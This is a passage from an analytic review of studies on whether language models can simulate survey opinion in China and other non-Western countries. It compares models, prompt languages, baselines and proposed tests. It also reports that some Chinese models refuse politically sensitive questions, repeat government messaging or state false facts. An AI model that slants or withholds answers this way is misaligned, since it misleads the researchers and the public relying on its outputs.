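Some of the apparent disadvantage of poorer countries may come from the surveys. If interviewers record answers carelessly, or people answer a confusing translation almost at random, no simulator can match the results closely. Let $R$ be the reliability of the survey answers, the share of their variance that is not random error. Then

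$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R}$$

A simulator with a true correlation of 0.30 in two countries would have a measured correlation of 0.27 where reliability is 0.8 and 0.21 where it is 0.5. That 0.06 gap is larger than the gap associated with a tenfold difference in income in the Global Preference Survey.

Random error mostly disappears from country averages, though. When the researchers randomly split each country's participants in the Global Preference Survey into halves, the two sets of country averages agreed almost perfectly (corrected correlation 0.984). Yet the errors in simulated country averages were still larger in poorer countries. Random error therefore cannot explain that pattern, but a fault that affects both halves equally, such as a sample with too many city dwellers, could.

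Poor translation of the prompts is another possible cause. The researchers used Google Translate for almost all of the languages, and errors in less widely written ones would lower scores for many poor countries, even if the model could predict their opinions well from accurately translated prompts.

The life satisfaction results are also hard to interpret because the regression, like the language models, did worst on people who were very dissatisfied. Countries such as Ethiopia and Zimbabwe have more of them, so any method would tend to make larger errors there. To attribute the larger errors to gaps in the models' knowledge, one would have to show that the models' errors exceed the regression's by more in poorer countries than in richer ones.

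### Studies without a clear Western advantage

Several comparisons do not show the pattern this view predicts. In the SimBench tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly higher on African opinion than on European opinion. Within Europe, Wang found only a weak regional pattern, and by one measure several Western European countries had some of the larger errors. In the life satisfaction study, two models had their smallest errors in the Netherlands and their largest in Ethiopia, as predicted. But Claude's errors were smallest in Malaysia, and Gemma's were smallest in Iraq and largest in Mexico.

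If all models learned the same Western picture of the world, they should make similar mistakes about the same people. An earlier study found that the groups models misrepresented varied by model and topic. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) repeated that study with newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, using World Values Survey questions on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and social trust. They divided the respondents into as many as 687 groups by country, age, education and other traits, then checked whether the groups that differed most in reality also differed most in the simulation.

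The median score for this was about 0.06, where 1 is a perfect match, even though the median score for matching each group's answers was about 0.83. So the models did differentiate between groups, but mostly between the wrong ones. This is evidence against a consistent bias in favour of one kind of person. It is weaker evidence about countries, because each group combines a country with several other traits, which could obscure a consistent disadvantage for one country.

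The simulated Global Preference Survey also supports this case. The eight models largely agreed about how men and women or young and old people differ, with an average correlation of 0.815 between their estimates. For differences between cultures, the correlation was only 0.300. The models may share some assumptions about other cultures, but they also seem to make many different mistakes.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the topic. Wang's model ranked European countries well on trust in the police and parliament, with correlations near 0.80, but badly on several questions about income, health and safety. Wang suggests this is because people write much more about whether citizens trust their country's institutions than about how safe they feel walking home at night. By that reasoning, a model might do better at predicting whether people in China are optimistic about AI, which journalists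 often cover, than which particular harms worry them.

### The same questions in every country

To separate unequal failure from general failure, researchers would have to put the same questions to the same model for many countries, and score every country with the same measure and the same kind of baseline. They could then calculate, for each country $c$,

$$G_c = \frac{\text{error of the simulation in country } c}{\text{error of the baseline in country } c}$$

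If $G_c$ is about the same everywhere, the model has no special difficulty with non-Western publics, even if its raw errors are larger for them. If $G_c$ is consistently higher outside the West, the unequal view is right. Dividing by the baseline error also helps when surveys are unreliable, because random errors in the answers make both the model's and the baseline's predictions look worse.

Chen and colleagues point out that two earlier benchmarks, WorldValuesBench and SocioBench, scored models on many countries but did not compare them with a prediction made without a language model. Those scores cannot show whether a country's opinions are hard to predict only for language models or for any method. Chen and colleagues included such baselines in their own comparison, but their American and international surveys asked different questions, and they did not separate the results by country.

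A further test could show whether the errors come from foreigners' ideas about the country. Researchers could ask Americans to guess how people in China answer questions about AI, then compare the guesses with the simulated answers. If the model and the Americans were wrong in the same direction on the same questions, that would support the last step of the explanation. If the model's errors were unrelated to the guesses, a general fault or a lack of information would be more likely. Gillespie and colleagues have asked people in 47 countries the same questions about AI, so the survey answers needed for both tests already exist.

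## Tests on opinions about AI itself

Most tests so far have scored simulated opinions on politics, values or well-being. As of early December 2026, searches in English had found no study that scores simulated Chinese, Indian or other non-Western answers about AI risk against a real survey. This gap is less surprising in light of *Missing the Margins* (2025), which reviewed 211 papers on how well language models represent different groups of people. More than a third of those papers never defined the population their findings apply to, and a large majority of the rest studied only the United States.

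The nearest substitutes are a test on Europeans' attitudes to AI at work and a test on facial recognition that includes 1,629 people in China.

### AI at work in Europe

D'Ecclesiis and colleagues took their human benchmark from an EU survey of spring 2024. It covered general attitudes to AI and digital technology, the effects people expected on working life, and specific uses of AI by employers, such as recruiting, monitoring and automatically dismissing staff. The questions about employers come closest to AI risk. Scores run from 1 to 4, with higher scores more favourable to AI.

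| Model | Error in the average, general attitudes | Error in the average, employers' uses | Correlation with real country averages, general attitudes | Correlation with real country averages, employers' uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.070 | −0.255 | 0.702 | 0.653 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.020 | −0.272 | 0.480 | 0.185 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.009 | −0.331 | 0.727 | 0.599 |
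| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.179 | −0.686 | 0.580 | 0.193 |

On general attitudes, three of the four models came within 0.07 of the real average. On employers' uses, all four portrayed Europeans as more hostile to AI than they are. These errors ranged from about 0.4 to 1 standard deviation, based on a standard deviation of about 0.65 estimated from how well ordinary statistical models predicted the real scores. Claude and Gemini still ranked the 27 countries fairly well by willingness to accept these uses, but GPT and Grok ranked them poorly. The study did not compare the rankings with a simple baseline such as Wang's average of neighbouring countries.

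At least in Europe, the general faults in simulating political opinion also appear in simulating opinion on AI. The language models produced answers that varied too little and exaggerated the differences between education groups, which were 1.3 to 2.8 times as large as the real ones on employers' uses of AI. The models' predictions had a correlation of 0.29 to 0.37 with individual scores, compared with 0.54 for the best ordinary statistical model, which had learned from other respondents' answers to the same questions. Contact with AI at work was the best predictor of real people's views of employers' uses, but only the fourth best in Claude's answers.

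*Artificial Data, Real Insights* (Timpone and Yang, 2024) describes a similar contrast in older models. Researchers at Google compared GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 500 people on eight questions about technology products. The simulated results were close to the real ones on helpfulness and comfort but far off on control, reliability and respect for privacy. The two models' answers were also closer to each other than to the human answers, so agreement between models is weak evidence that either is right.

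A simulation of Chinese opinion could therefore reproduce the well-known optimism and still misrepresent how people feel about surveillance or losing their jobs. The European results do not show in which direction it would err.

### Facial recognition in four countries

*Evaluating Silicon Sampling* (Ma, 2025) used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 to simulate 6,076 people who had answered an earlier survey on facial recognition: 1,629 in China, 1,537 in Germany, 1,512 in Britain and 1,398 in the United States. The models rated the technology from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly accept), first in general, then in public and in the private sphere.

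Ma gave the models three versions of each persona. The first contained only demographic traits: age, gender, income, education, ethnic minority status and rural or urban residence. The second contained only the person's experience and views of facial recognition, including how often they used it and what they thought of its effects and reliability. The third combined the two. The table gives the range across the three models and three questions.

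| Persona prompt | Mean absolute error, in scale steps | Quadratic weighted kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic traits | 0.90 to 1.73 | −0.02 to 0.06 |
| Experience and views | 0.75 to 1.12 | 0.25 to 0.42 |
| Both | 0.79 to 0.95 | 0.37 to 0.45 |

When the models were given only demographic traits, their simulated answers bore almost no relation to the real ones. The worst result was Claude's on the private sphere, where it missed by an average of 1.73 steps. Always answering "neither oppose nor accept" would miss by that much only if at least 73% of the real respondents held a strong view, so Claude very probably did worse than that.

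Adding experience and views to the prompt raised kappa to about 0.4, which Ma calls moderate agreement. But the added facts nearly reveal the answer. In Ma's sample prompt, the person uses facial recognition every day, believes it increases efficiency and considers it more reliable than other ways of identifying people. The model then has to say whether this person accepts facial recognition. Ma does not report a regression on the same facts, which would be the natural baseline. A researcher who already knows these facts about each respondent also has little reason to simulate the rest.

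The study can't show how well the models simulate people in China, because Ma combines the four countries and leaves results by country to future work. The sample prompt names no country, and country is not among the listed persona variables. The demographic prompt for a 32-year-old rural woman with a degree and a high income would be the same whether she lived in Sichuan or Ohio. If acceptance differs between the four countries, the models could not reproduce the difference from these prompts, so the near-zero agreement may understate what they could do with a country label. Someone could easily rerun the prompts with the label and score the Chinese respondents separately.

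### The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework

The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* proposes a test designed for opinions about AI in many countries. The model receives a group's demographic profile and its real answers to earlier questions, then predicts what share of the group would choose each answer to a new question. The score depends on how close this prediction is to the group's real response distribution. In the project's example, the group is young urban American women, of whom 70% find emotional bonds with pets completely acceptable and 40% are neutral about bonds with fictional characters. The model must predict their answers to a question about emotional bonds with AI chatbots.

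The real answers come from Global Dialogues, a series of online consultations about AI. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, six of them in 2025 involved more than 10,000 people in over 70 countries. Regions differ sharply on some questions, including whether AI could be conscious. Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, reports that 36% of participants had at some point felt that an AI seemed truly conscious or understanding. People in Arabic-speaking regions flatly rejected the idea of AI consciousness, while southern Europeans were more open to it. A model that predicted the same attitude for every region would fail on this question.

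One stated aim of the framework is to check whether a model does equally well across populations, which would directly address the dispute over non-Western publics. But the project's posts about the framework report no scores for any model or country. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) notes that the project had released the method through a series of posts instead of a technical paper. The project plans a public leaderboard, which could eventually include scores by country.

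Those scores would be reliable only with many participants. If the 10,000 people were divided evenly among six dialogues and 70 countries, each dialogue would have about 24 people per country. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, a random sample of that size would differ from the true share by about 8 percentage points on average, so even a perfect prediction would appear to be off by that much. Reducing this error to 3 points would take about 180 people per country in each dialogue. The posts do not include the number of participants, if any, who live in China.

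The framework also needs a simple baseline, which the project's description of the scoring does not mention. Since the model sees the group's earlier answers, one baseline would be to copy the response distribution from the most similar earlier question. If attitudes to bonds with fictional characters closely match attitudes to bonds with chatbots, a model could score well without knowing anything about the group.

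The human answers also differ from ordinary poll results, because participants in Global Dialogues consider trade-offs and other people's views before the project records their judgments. A model that predicted those judgments well might still be wrong about what the same people would say if a pollster called them unexpectedly.

### Is AI risk harder to simulate than other topics?

Opinion about AI changes quickly, as surveys have shown in Brazil and India, for example, and this may make simulations of it less accurate. That is still a conjecture, though a result from South Korea gives it some support. Kim and Cho found that their simulations overestimated how many Koreans had used generative AI. The survey dated from the summer of 2024, while Gemini, one of the two models, had training data up to January 2025 and was run in July 2026, so its answers may have described Korea at a later date.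 Kim and Cho call the error consistent with the difference in dates but do not claim to have proved the cause, and they measured use of AI, not opinions about it.

Surveys also show that many people have mixed or unsettled views. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77% of respondents were enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots and 70% were worried about the risks, so at least 47% felt both. Global Dialogues produced very different results on nearly the same question. Agnew reports that 37% of people said AI could make better decisions for them than their government representatives. In the Collective Intelligence Project's review of 2025, 58% said AI could do so better than local elected representatives. The wording, the participants or their opinions must have changed.

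Nobody has shown that unsettled views make AI risk harder to simulate than other subjects. One could test this by asking the same people about AI twice, two weeks apart, as Park and colleagues did with the General Social Survey. If people changed their answers more often about AI than about other topics, the best possible accuracy in predicting individuals would be lower. Predictions of national totals would be affected less, because many of those changes would cancel out.

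A third possibility is that English text dominates the debate about extinction, so models give simulated Chinese respondents the worries of English-speaking writers. Both parts of this claim are conjecture, but researchers could test it by having models simulate the Beijing students, who ranked misaligned AI last among five possible causes of human extinction. If the claim is right, the simulated students should rank misaligned AI higher.

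Models may also have learned a standard way of talking about AI, and the evidence for this is better. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. AI researchers were asked the same question in 2023.

| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
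| --- | --- | --- |
| Median estimate | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean estimate | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Range of the middle 90% | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation, in percentage points | 4.6 | 23.0 |

The models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of their answers. Newer models agreed with each other more closely than older ones did. Models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than those from American developers.

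This shows that models answer the question in much the same way, but not why they do. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect the training text, including published polls of experts, and choices the companies made in alignment training. The idea that the models' own view affects simulated respondents is also conjecture, because Kauk used a single English prompt and no personas. A model told to answer as a Chinese factory worker might give an answer unrelated to its usual 10%.

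Researchers also can't assume that models lean one way on every question about AI. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. But when models were shown how well each had performed and asked to choose between them, they generally picked the algorithm even though it had done worse. If simulated respondents inherit this inconsistency, they could appear wary of AI on a rating scale but favour it in a choice between two options.

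### A test against last year's survey

The most direct test is whether a simulation predicts the next national survey better than the previous survey does. This test would also provide a standard of accuracy. According to eWEEK, nobody has agreed on how accurate a simulated public must be to count as representative.

A researcher would choose a survey that regularly asks the same questions about AI in many countries, as Ipsos does. The questions should cover specific harms as well as general optimism. The researcher would publish the predictions and the exact prompts and models before the new survey results came out, so that no model could have memorized the answers. The researcher should also run the same personas with and without the country label to measure its effect, and ask each model to estimate the national results directly. Kim and Cho paid about $25 for 8,000 Gemini personas. At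 that rate, 1,000 personas in each of 30 countries would cost around $100.

For country $c$ and question $q$, let $p_{c,q}$ be the new result, $p^{\text{old}}_{c,q}$ the previous one and $\hat p_{c,q}$ the simulated one. With $Q$ questions, the advantage of the simulation is

$$A_c = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q}\Big(\,|p^{\text{old}}_{c,q}-p_{c,q}| - |\hat p_{c,q}-p_{c,q}|\,\Big)$$

A positive $A_c$ means that the simulation came closer than the old survey. A difference works better here than the ratio $G_c$, which becomes very large when the old result is still almost exactly right. Repeating last year's figures gives an $A_c$ of 0, so a model can score above 0 only by predicting how opinion has changed.

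How hard it is for a simulation to beat an old survey depends on the country. Between 2022 and late 2024, the share of people who saw more benefits than risks in AI fell by 27 points in Brazil and 17 in India. In China, Ipsos recorded a rise of about nine points on a similar question between 2022 and 2025. A simulation that missed by 14 points everywhere would have been more accurate than the old survey by 13 points in Brazil and 3 in India, but less accurate by 5 in China. If the surveys were only a year apart, the old Chinese result would probably be even harder to beat.

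$A_c$ shows whether a simulation was worth running in a given country. It cannot show on its own whether models simulate Chinese opinion less accurately than American opinion, because it also depends on how much opinion changed in each country. Testing that requires comparing the simulation's errors, $|\hat p_{c,q}-p_{c,q}|$, across countries. A positive $A_c$ in most countries, including China, would be the best evidence yet for the defenders.

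Small differences would mean little, because two random samples of 1,000 people would differ by about 1.8 points on average on an evenly split question even if opinion stayed the same. Errors on different questions in the same country are likely to be related, since a model that makes Chinese respondents too optimistic will do so repeatedly. Thirty countries with ten questions each therefore provide much less evidence than 300 independent tests would.

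China has no earlier national result on extinction or loss of control to use as a baseline, so someone would first have to add those questions to a Chinese survey. Until that survey had a second round, the baseline could be the average result from surveys in neighbouring countries that had asked the same questions.

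## Chinese opinion, Chinese prompts and Chinese models

Researchers who distrust simulated Chinese opinion often hope to improve it by asking the questions in Chinese or by using a model built in China. Both ideas follow from the training-text explanation. A Chinese prompt should draw on what Chinese people have written, and a Chinese company presumably trains its models on more of that writing than an American company does. The tests so far cover politics, family and morals, but not AI risk.

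### Five models and 2,000 Chinese respondents

The most direct test is *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which compares three Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5) with two American ones (OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3). The human benchmark was a random sample of 2,000 from the more than 470,000 people in China who answered Zuobiao, an online survey of political views.

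Each prompt told the model to imagine being a Chinese citizen and gave a respondent's gender, age, education and income. For each of five statements, the model then chose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The statements were about whether the rich deserve better medical care, whether the state must give foreign aid, whether children should study the Chinese classics, whether popularity is the measure of art, and whether the state should set the minimum wage.

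The Chinese models had no steady home advantage. DeepSeek-V3 led on foreign aid and art, but by only one percentage point. The one large difference was on medical care, where Qwen matched 54% of respondents and DeepSeek-V3 matched 36%. The gap comes mostly from people with low incomes:

| Model | Low income (878 people) | Middle income (770) | High income (352) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14% | 54% | 50% |
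| Qwen2.5 | 55% | 57% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 | 11% | 57% | 27% |

Qwen was the most accurate of the four models on low-income Chinese respondents, but it gave the same answer for 99.9% of them, regardless of age, gender or education. About 55% of the real low-income respondents had chosen that answer, so Qwen did exactly as well as a baseline that always picks the most common one. The other three models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. They must have given most low-income respondents an opinion that few of them held.

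DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, often gave no usable answer. On the American questions that Qi and colleagues also asked, 57% of its replies were invalid on average, ranging from none on immigration to 99.6% on abortion. On the Chinese questions, the figure was about 48%. The printed examples show two kinds of failure. On abortion and gun control, R1 began to reason about the persona but never reached an answer. On art and foreign aid, it skipped the reasoning and produced an official statement praising the Communist Party instead of picking a number.

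R1's invalid replies were more common on the American questions, so censorship is only part of the explanation. It also does not affect all DeepSeek models equally, since DeepSeek-V3 gave no invalid replies on either country's questions.

### What an opt-in survey can prove

People choose to take the Zuobiao survey, so its respondents do not represent China's population. Of the 2,000 in the sample, 83% had a college degree, several times the national share. A simulation could match their distribution of answers exactly and still be far from Chinese public opinion.

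Giving more weight to people without degrees would help only partly, because those who seek out a long political questionnaire probably differ from those who don't. In notation suggested by Argyle and colleagues' method, the survey measures $P(V \mid B, \text{took part})$, while a simulator of the public should supply $P(V \mid B)$.

For example, only 338 people in the sample had no degree, so at least 540 of the 878 with low incomes had one. Many of them may have been students or recent graduates. DeepSeek-V3's 14% is a poor result for this group, but it is weak evidence of how well the model would simulate farmers or factory workers.

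Other conclusions don't depend on who took part. All the models received the same 2,000 profiles, so comparing them is fair. Qwen's near-uniform answers would be a fault with any sample, because they didn't reflect the rest of the profile.

Comparisons between countries are much weaker. *Representation Bias in Political Sample Simulations with Large Language Models* (Qi, Lyu and Luo, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 simulated Zuobiao respondents little better than random guessing and did better with Americans. But the American profiles included party and ideology, whereas the Zuobiao profiles in the later study contained nothing about politics. The Chinese questions in that study also had four answer options, while the American ones had two or three. Under those conditions, a model that understood both countries equally well would get a lower score for China.

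### GPT-4o was often closer to Chinese averages than to American ones

The World Values Survey allows a fairer comparison because people in both countries answered the same questions. Jiang, Wei and Zhang (2024), in *Donald Trumps in the Virtual Polls*, had GPT-4o answer as 2,429 of the survey's Chinese respondents and 2,507 of its American ones, using the same kinds of traits to describe both groups. The figures below are calculated from their published averages and given in scale steps. The gaps are absolute differences, so they don't show which country scored higher.

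| Subject | Average error, China | Average error, United States | Real gap between countries | Simulated gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social values (9 questions) | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 1.75 |
| Trust (6 questions) | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Ethical norms (8 questions) | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.40 | 0.78 |

On social values and trust, GPT-4o was much closer to Chinese opinion than to American opinion, the opposite of what the unequal view predicts. On ethical norms, which have a ten-point scale, it was about equally inaccurate for both countries. The model may have memorized some of the survey averages, since the results came out before its training ended in October 2023. But memorization would have helped with both countries, so it does not easily explain why the model's estimates were more accurate for China.

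The same model, simulating the same people, doubled the difference between the two countries on social values and nearly removed it on trust. A model that gets the national difference right on one subject may therefore get it wrong on another, even within a single survey.

GPT-4o's largest error in simulating Chinese respondents was on homosexuality. On a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), real Chinese respondents averaged 2.3 and simulated ones 5.7. Across the eight ethical questions, the simulated Chinese averages correlated at 0.97 with the real American averages but only 0.72 with the real Chinese ones. The simulated Chinese respondents were stricter about homosexuality than the simulated American ones, but they ranked the acts from least to most acceptable much as Americans do.

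### Models built in China also resemble Americans

Chinese models show that pattern too, so it may not be due to GPT-4o having an American maker. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked ten Chinese and ten American models 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable. They compared the answers with those of 2,808 people in China and 2,357 in the United States. They also used a 36-item questionnaire on moral values, with about 500 participants from each country.

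To compare a person's answers $h$ with a model's answers $m$, they first standardised each set so that it averaged zero, then calculated

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_j h_j m_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j h_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j m_j^2}}$$

where $j$ runs over the questions. After that standardisation, this is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of answers. It shows whether the person and the model agree about which acts are worse than others, but not whether one of them is more permissive overall.

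On both surveys, the Chinese and American models resembled Americans more than they resembled Chinese people. On the justifiability questions, their similarity to Americans was on average about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people, and this gap was only about 0.03 smaller for models made in China.

The result from the moral questionnaire is harder to interpret because even the Chinese participants' average answers were slightly more similar to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. A model that gave the average Chinese answers would therefore have seemed American by this measure. Haslett and colleagues checked for this and found that all 20 models leaned further towards the Americans than the Chinese average did. The World Values Survey questions did not have this problem, so they are better evidence.

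These tests compared models' default answers, not answers given while simulating a respondent. But Haslett's team also told the models that they were Chinese or American nationals. Matching that nationality to the human respondents' raised similarity by only 0.038, far too little to close the gap.

 
Matching that nationality to the human respondents raised the similarity by only 0.038, far too little to close the gap.

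In a study of family ideals, a Chinese model also showed the usual faults of simulated respondents. *AI as Respondent* (Peng, Aassve and Cavalli, 2026) used surveys in which 5,186 people in China and 5,906 in the United States rated descriptions of families that varied in features such as income and communication. GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models, playing these respondents, ranked the features in broadly the right order. But their ratings varied less than people's, with a variance of 1.1 to 2.1 compared with 2.4 to 2.6, and did not reproduce the differences between men's and women's ratings.

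The models also gave too much weight to harmony and the community's respect as marks of an ideal family. If they show the same bias on questions about AI, simulated respondents may give the answer that sounds proper, which in China is probably optimism, instead of the one people hold.

### Asking in Chinese changes answers more than it corrects them

When Qi and colleagues repeated the Zuobiao test in Chinese, most models became more accurate on medical care, and Qwen and GPT-4o also improved on art. Accuracy did not improve consistently on the other questions, and DeepSeek-V3 gained little on most of them, even though it is a Chinese model. Haslett and colleagues found that matching the prompt language to the respondents' language raised similarity on the justifiability questions by 0.042, about as much as naming the nationality did.

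Telling a model which country to answer for may work better in English than in Chinese. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) tested DeepSeek and GPT models and found that this country label reduced a model's total distance from American and Chinese answers by 18.7% in English but only 4.9% in Chinese. Most of the English gain came from prompts that named China. The label probably adds less in Chinese because the language already hints at the country. Models also differed a good deal. Without a label, Chinese prompts brought GPT-4.1 close to Chinese answers, but GPT-4o stayed closer to American ones.

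The language of a prompt can still change a model's answers without making them more accurate. For *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, a preliminary draft, Han and Liu put 260 World Values Survey questions to GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models in English, simplified Chinese (used in mainland China) and traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan). They asked each question 300 times in each language. On most questions the response distributions were similar across languages, but on some they differed substantially. Overall, answers from different models in the same language were more alike than answers from the same model in different languages.

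Simplified and traditional Chinese produced nearly the same answers. If models used the script to infer where the respondent lives, answers in traditional characters should move towards Taiwanese opinion. Han and Liu also placed the models and about 6,800 people from the United States, Taiwan and mainland China on a common ideological scale, and the models were clearly separate from the people in all three languages.

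The effect of language also depends on the subject. Zhou and Zhang (2023), in *Red AI?*, asked GPT-3.5, now long obsolete, 533 questions about political problems in China and the United States, once in each language. They scored the tone of each answer from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive):

| | Questions about China | Questions about the United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asked in English | −0.56 | −0.33 |
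| Asked in Chinese | −0.16 | −0.32 |

In Zhou and Zhang's study, switching to Chinese made the model's answers about China much less negative but made almost no difference to its answers about the United States. They suggest that the model is more lenient towards the country whose language it is using, but their figures better fit a narrower explanation, that the prompt language mainly affects answers about China. If so, a question about China's AI regulations should be more sensitive to the prompt language than a question about AI in general.

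### The public, the published record and the permitted line

A model's answer in Chinese can reflect what people in China would tell a pollster, which is what a simulation is supposed to reproduce. It can also reflect the Chinese text the model learned from, which includes state media and lacks whatever censors removed, and what the company that built the model allows it to say. These three probably differ most on politics, including opinion of government policy, on which *Simulating the people's voice* (Che, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT.

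Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence about the published record in *State media control influences large language models*. They searched a large public collection of training text for wording from news articles that the Chinese government had scripted and from articles in an official app for studying Xi Jinping's ideas. About 1.6% of the Chinese documents matched, roughly 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the wording had spread to other parts of the web.

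They then trained an open model, Llama 2, on more Chinese text. Training on 6,400 scripted articles made its answers in Chinese more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web pages had a similar but weaker effect.

Commercial models behave as expected from this experiment. Human judges compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions about Chinese politics, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose the Chinese-language answer about half the time, as expected by chance. Waight and colleagues replicated their main results with the newest models available in 2026.

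This is a problem for anyone using Chinese prompts to elicit the views of Chinese people. Such prompts also elicit the views of the institutions that write and filter Chinese text, even in American models that no Chinese regulator controls.

### Rules and refusals

Chinese companies must also follow the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. The measures require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before release, and regulators can penalise companies that break the rules.

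In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics and measured how often they refused to answer. Many of the questions were about dissidents, protests and other subjects that the government censors. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. No model from outside China refused more than 3%. Some of the Chinese models' answers were false, including one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

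All the models Pan and Xu tested in both languages refused more often in Chinese, but a model's country of origin mattered more than the language. On the 30 less sensitive questions, the gap in refusal rates between Chinese and other models was much smaller. Pan and Xu take this as a sign that weaker technology or different customers cannot fully explain the refusals, but they caution that their study does not prove the regulations caused the refusals.

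Pan and Xu's result seems to contradict Han and Liu's finding that language matters more than the model, but the studies measured different things. Han and Liu compared answers to survey questions, most of which are not sensitive, while Pan and Xu counted refusals on subjects that Chinese companies have reason to avoid. Language can also strongly affect how often a particular model refuses. When NIST, the US government's standards agency, tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, it found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic.

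Refusals can bend a simulated public even if every remaining answer is right. Let $p_k$ be the share of simulated respondents who would choose option $k$, and $r_k$ the probability that the model refuses when it plays one of them. The researcher then records

$$\tilde p_k = \frac{(1-r_k)\,p_k}{\sum_j (1-r_j)\,p_j}$$

Suppose 30% of a public is critical of a policy, and the model refuses 60% of the time when playing a critic but 5% of the time when playing a supporter (the numbers are invented). The simulated share of critics would be about 15%. If the model refused equally often for both groups, the share would still be 30%. None of these studies measured whether refusals depend on the simulated person's opinion, so nobody knows how large this distortion is.

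Researchers can count refusals, but an official view is harder to notice when the model gives it as a valid answer. When DeepSeek-R1 replied to the foreign aid question with a statement of government policy, Qi and colleagues could discard the reply. If the model had expressed the same policy by choosing "strongly agree", they would have recorded it as the opinion of a Chinese citizen.

American models also refuse some survey questions. In tests by Haslett's team, five models, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, always declined some of the questions about whether acts such as abortion are justifiable. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o stopped declining when they were given a nationality, but GPT-4 did not.

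### Telling the three apart

A researcher could separate the three influences, at least roughly, by running the same personas and questions in both languages on both Chinese and American models.

| Comparison | What a difference would suggest |
| --- | --- |
| Chinese and English prompts, same American model | The published record in Chinese affects the answers |
| Chinese and American models, both prompted in Chinese | The permitted line affects the answers, or the companies used different training text |
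| Simulated answers and a survey of people in China | The simulation does not match the public |

The comparison between models is the least conclusive, because Chinese and American companies differ in more than the rules they follow. Comparing answers to sensitive and harmless questions, as Pan and Xu did, would help. If a Chinese model differed from an American one only on sensitive questions, the rules its company follows would be a more likely cause than its training text.

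The survey is also an imperfect measure of public opinion, since some respondents may give the officially acceptable answer instead of their own view. A model that repeated the official line would then appear to match public opinion more closely than it does.

### Does this apply to AI risk?

The evidence on refusals probably matters less for AI risk than for politics. The gap in refusals shrank on less sensitive subjects, and whether AI will take people's jobs is a much less sensitive question than what happened to a dissident. But some questions about AI involve politics, including those about surveillance, election manipulation and whether the government regulates AI well. A Chinese model could evade questions about facial recognition cameras even if it answers freely about medical AI.

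The evidence on the published record is more concerning. The Chinese government promotes AI, so state media probably cover it favourably, and models would learn from that coverage. Waight and colleagues tested political leaders and institutions, not technology, so this is an inference. Chinese models' answers are also not uniformly optimistic about AI. In Kauk's study, they gave slightly higher estimates of existential risk than American models did.

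For general optimism about AI, the three influences would all push a simulation in the same direction. Gillespie and colleagues found that 69% of people in China think the benefits outweigh the risks, and official sources are presumably at least as positive. A model could therefore get close to the survey result by repeating state media, even if it had learned nothing about the public.

Questions about particular harms are a better test, because public opinion is more likely to differ from the official line on them. Most Chinese respondents in the same survey were concerned about AI's possible harms, including the manipulation of elections. If a simulation matched the 69% but greatly understated these concerns, and understated them more in Chinese than in English, the published record would be a likely cause.

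The problem could also affect simulations of other non-Western publics. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* tested Chinese models with questions about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities in other countries. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to the Chinese government's messaging about a third of the time and DeepSeek about a quarter, regardless of which country the question was about. Someone using one of these models to simulate Nigerian opinion on AI surveillance could get the Chinese government's position instead.

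## Whether survey data can repair the simulation

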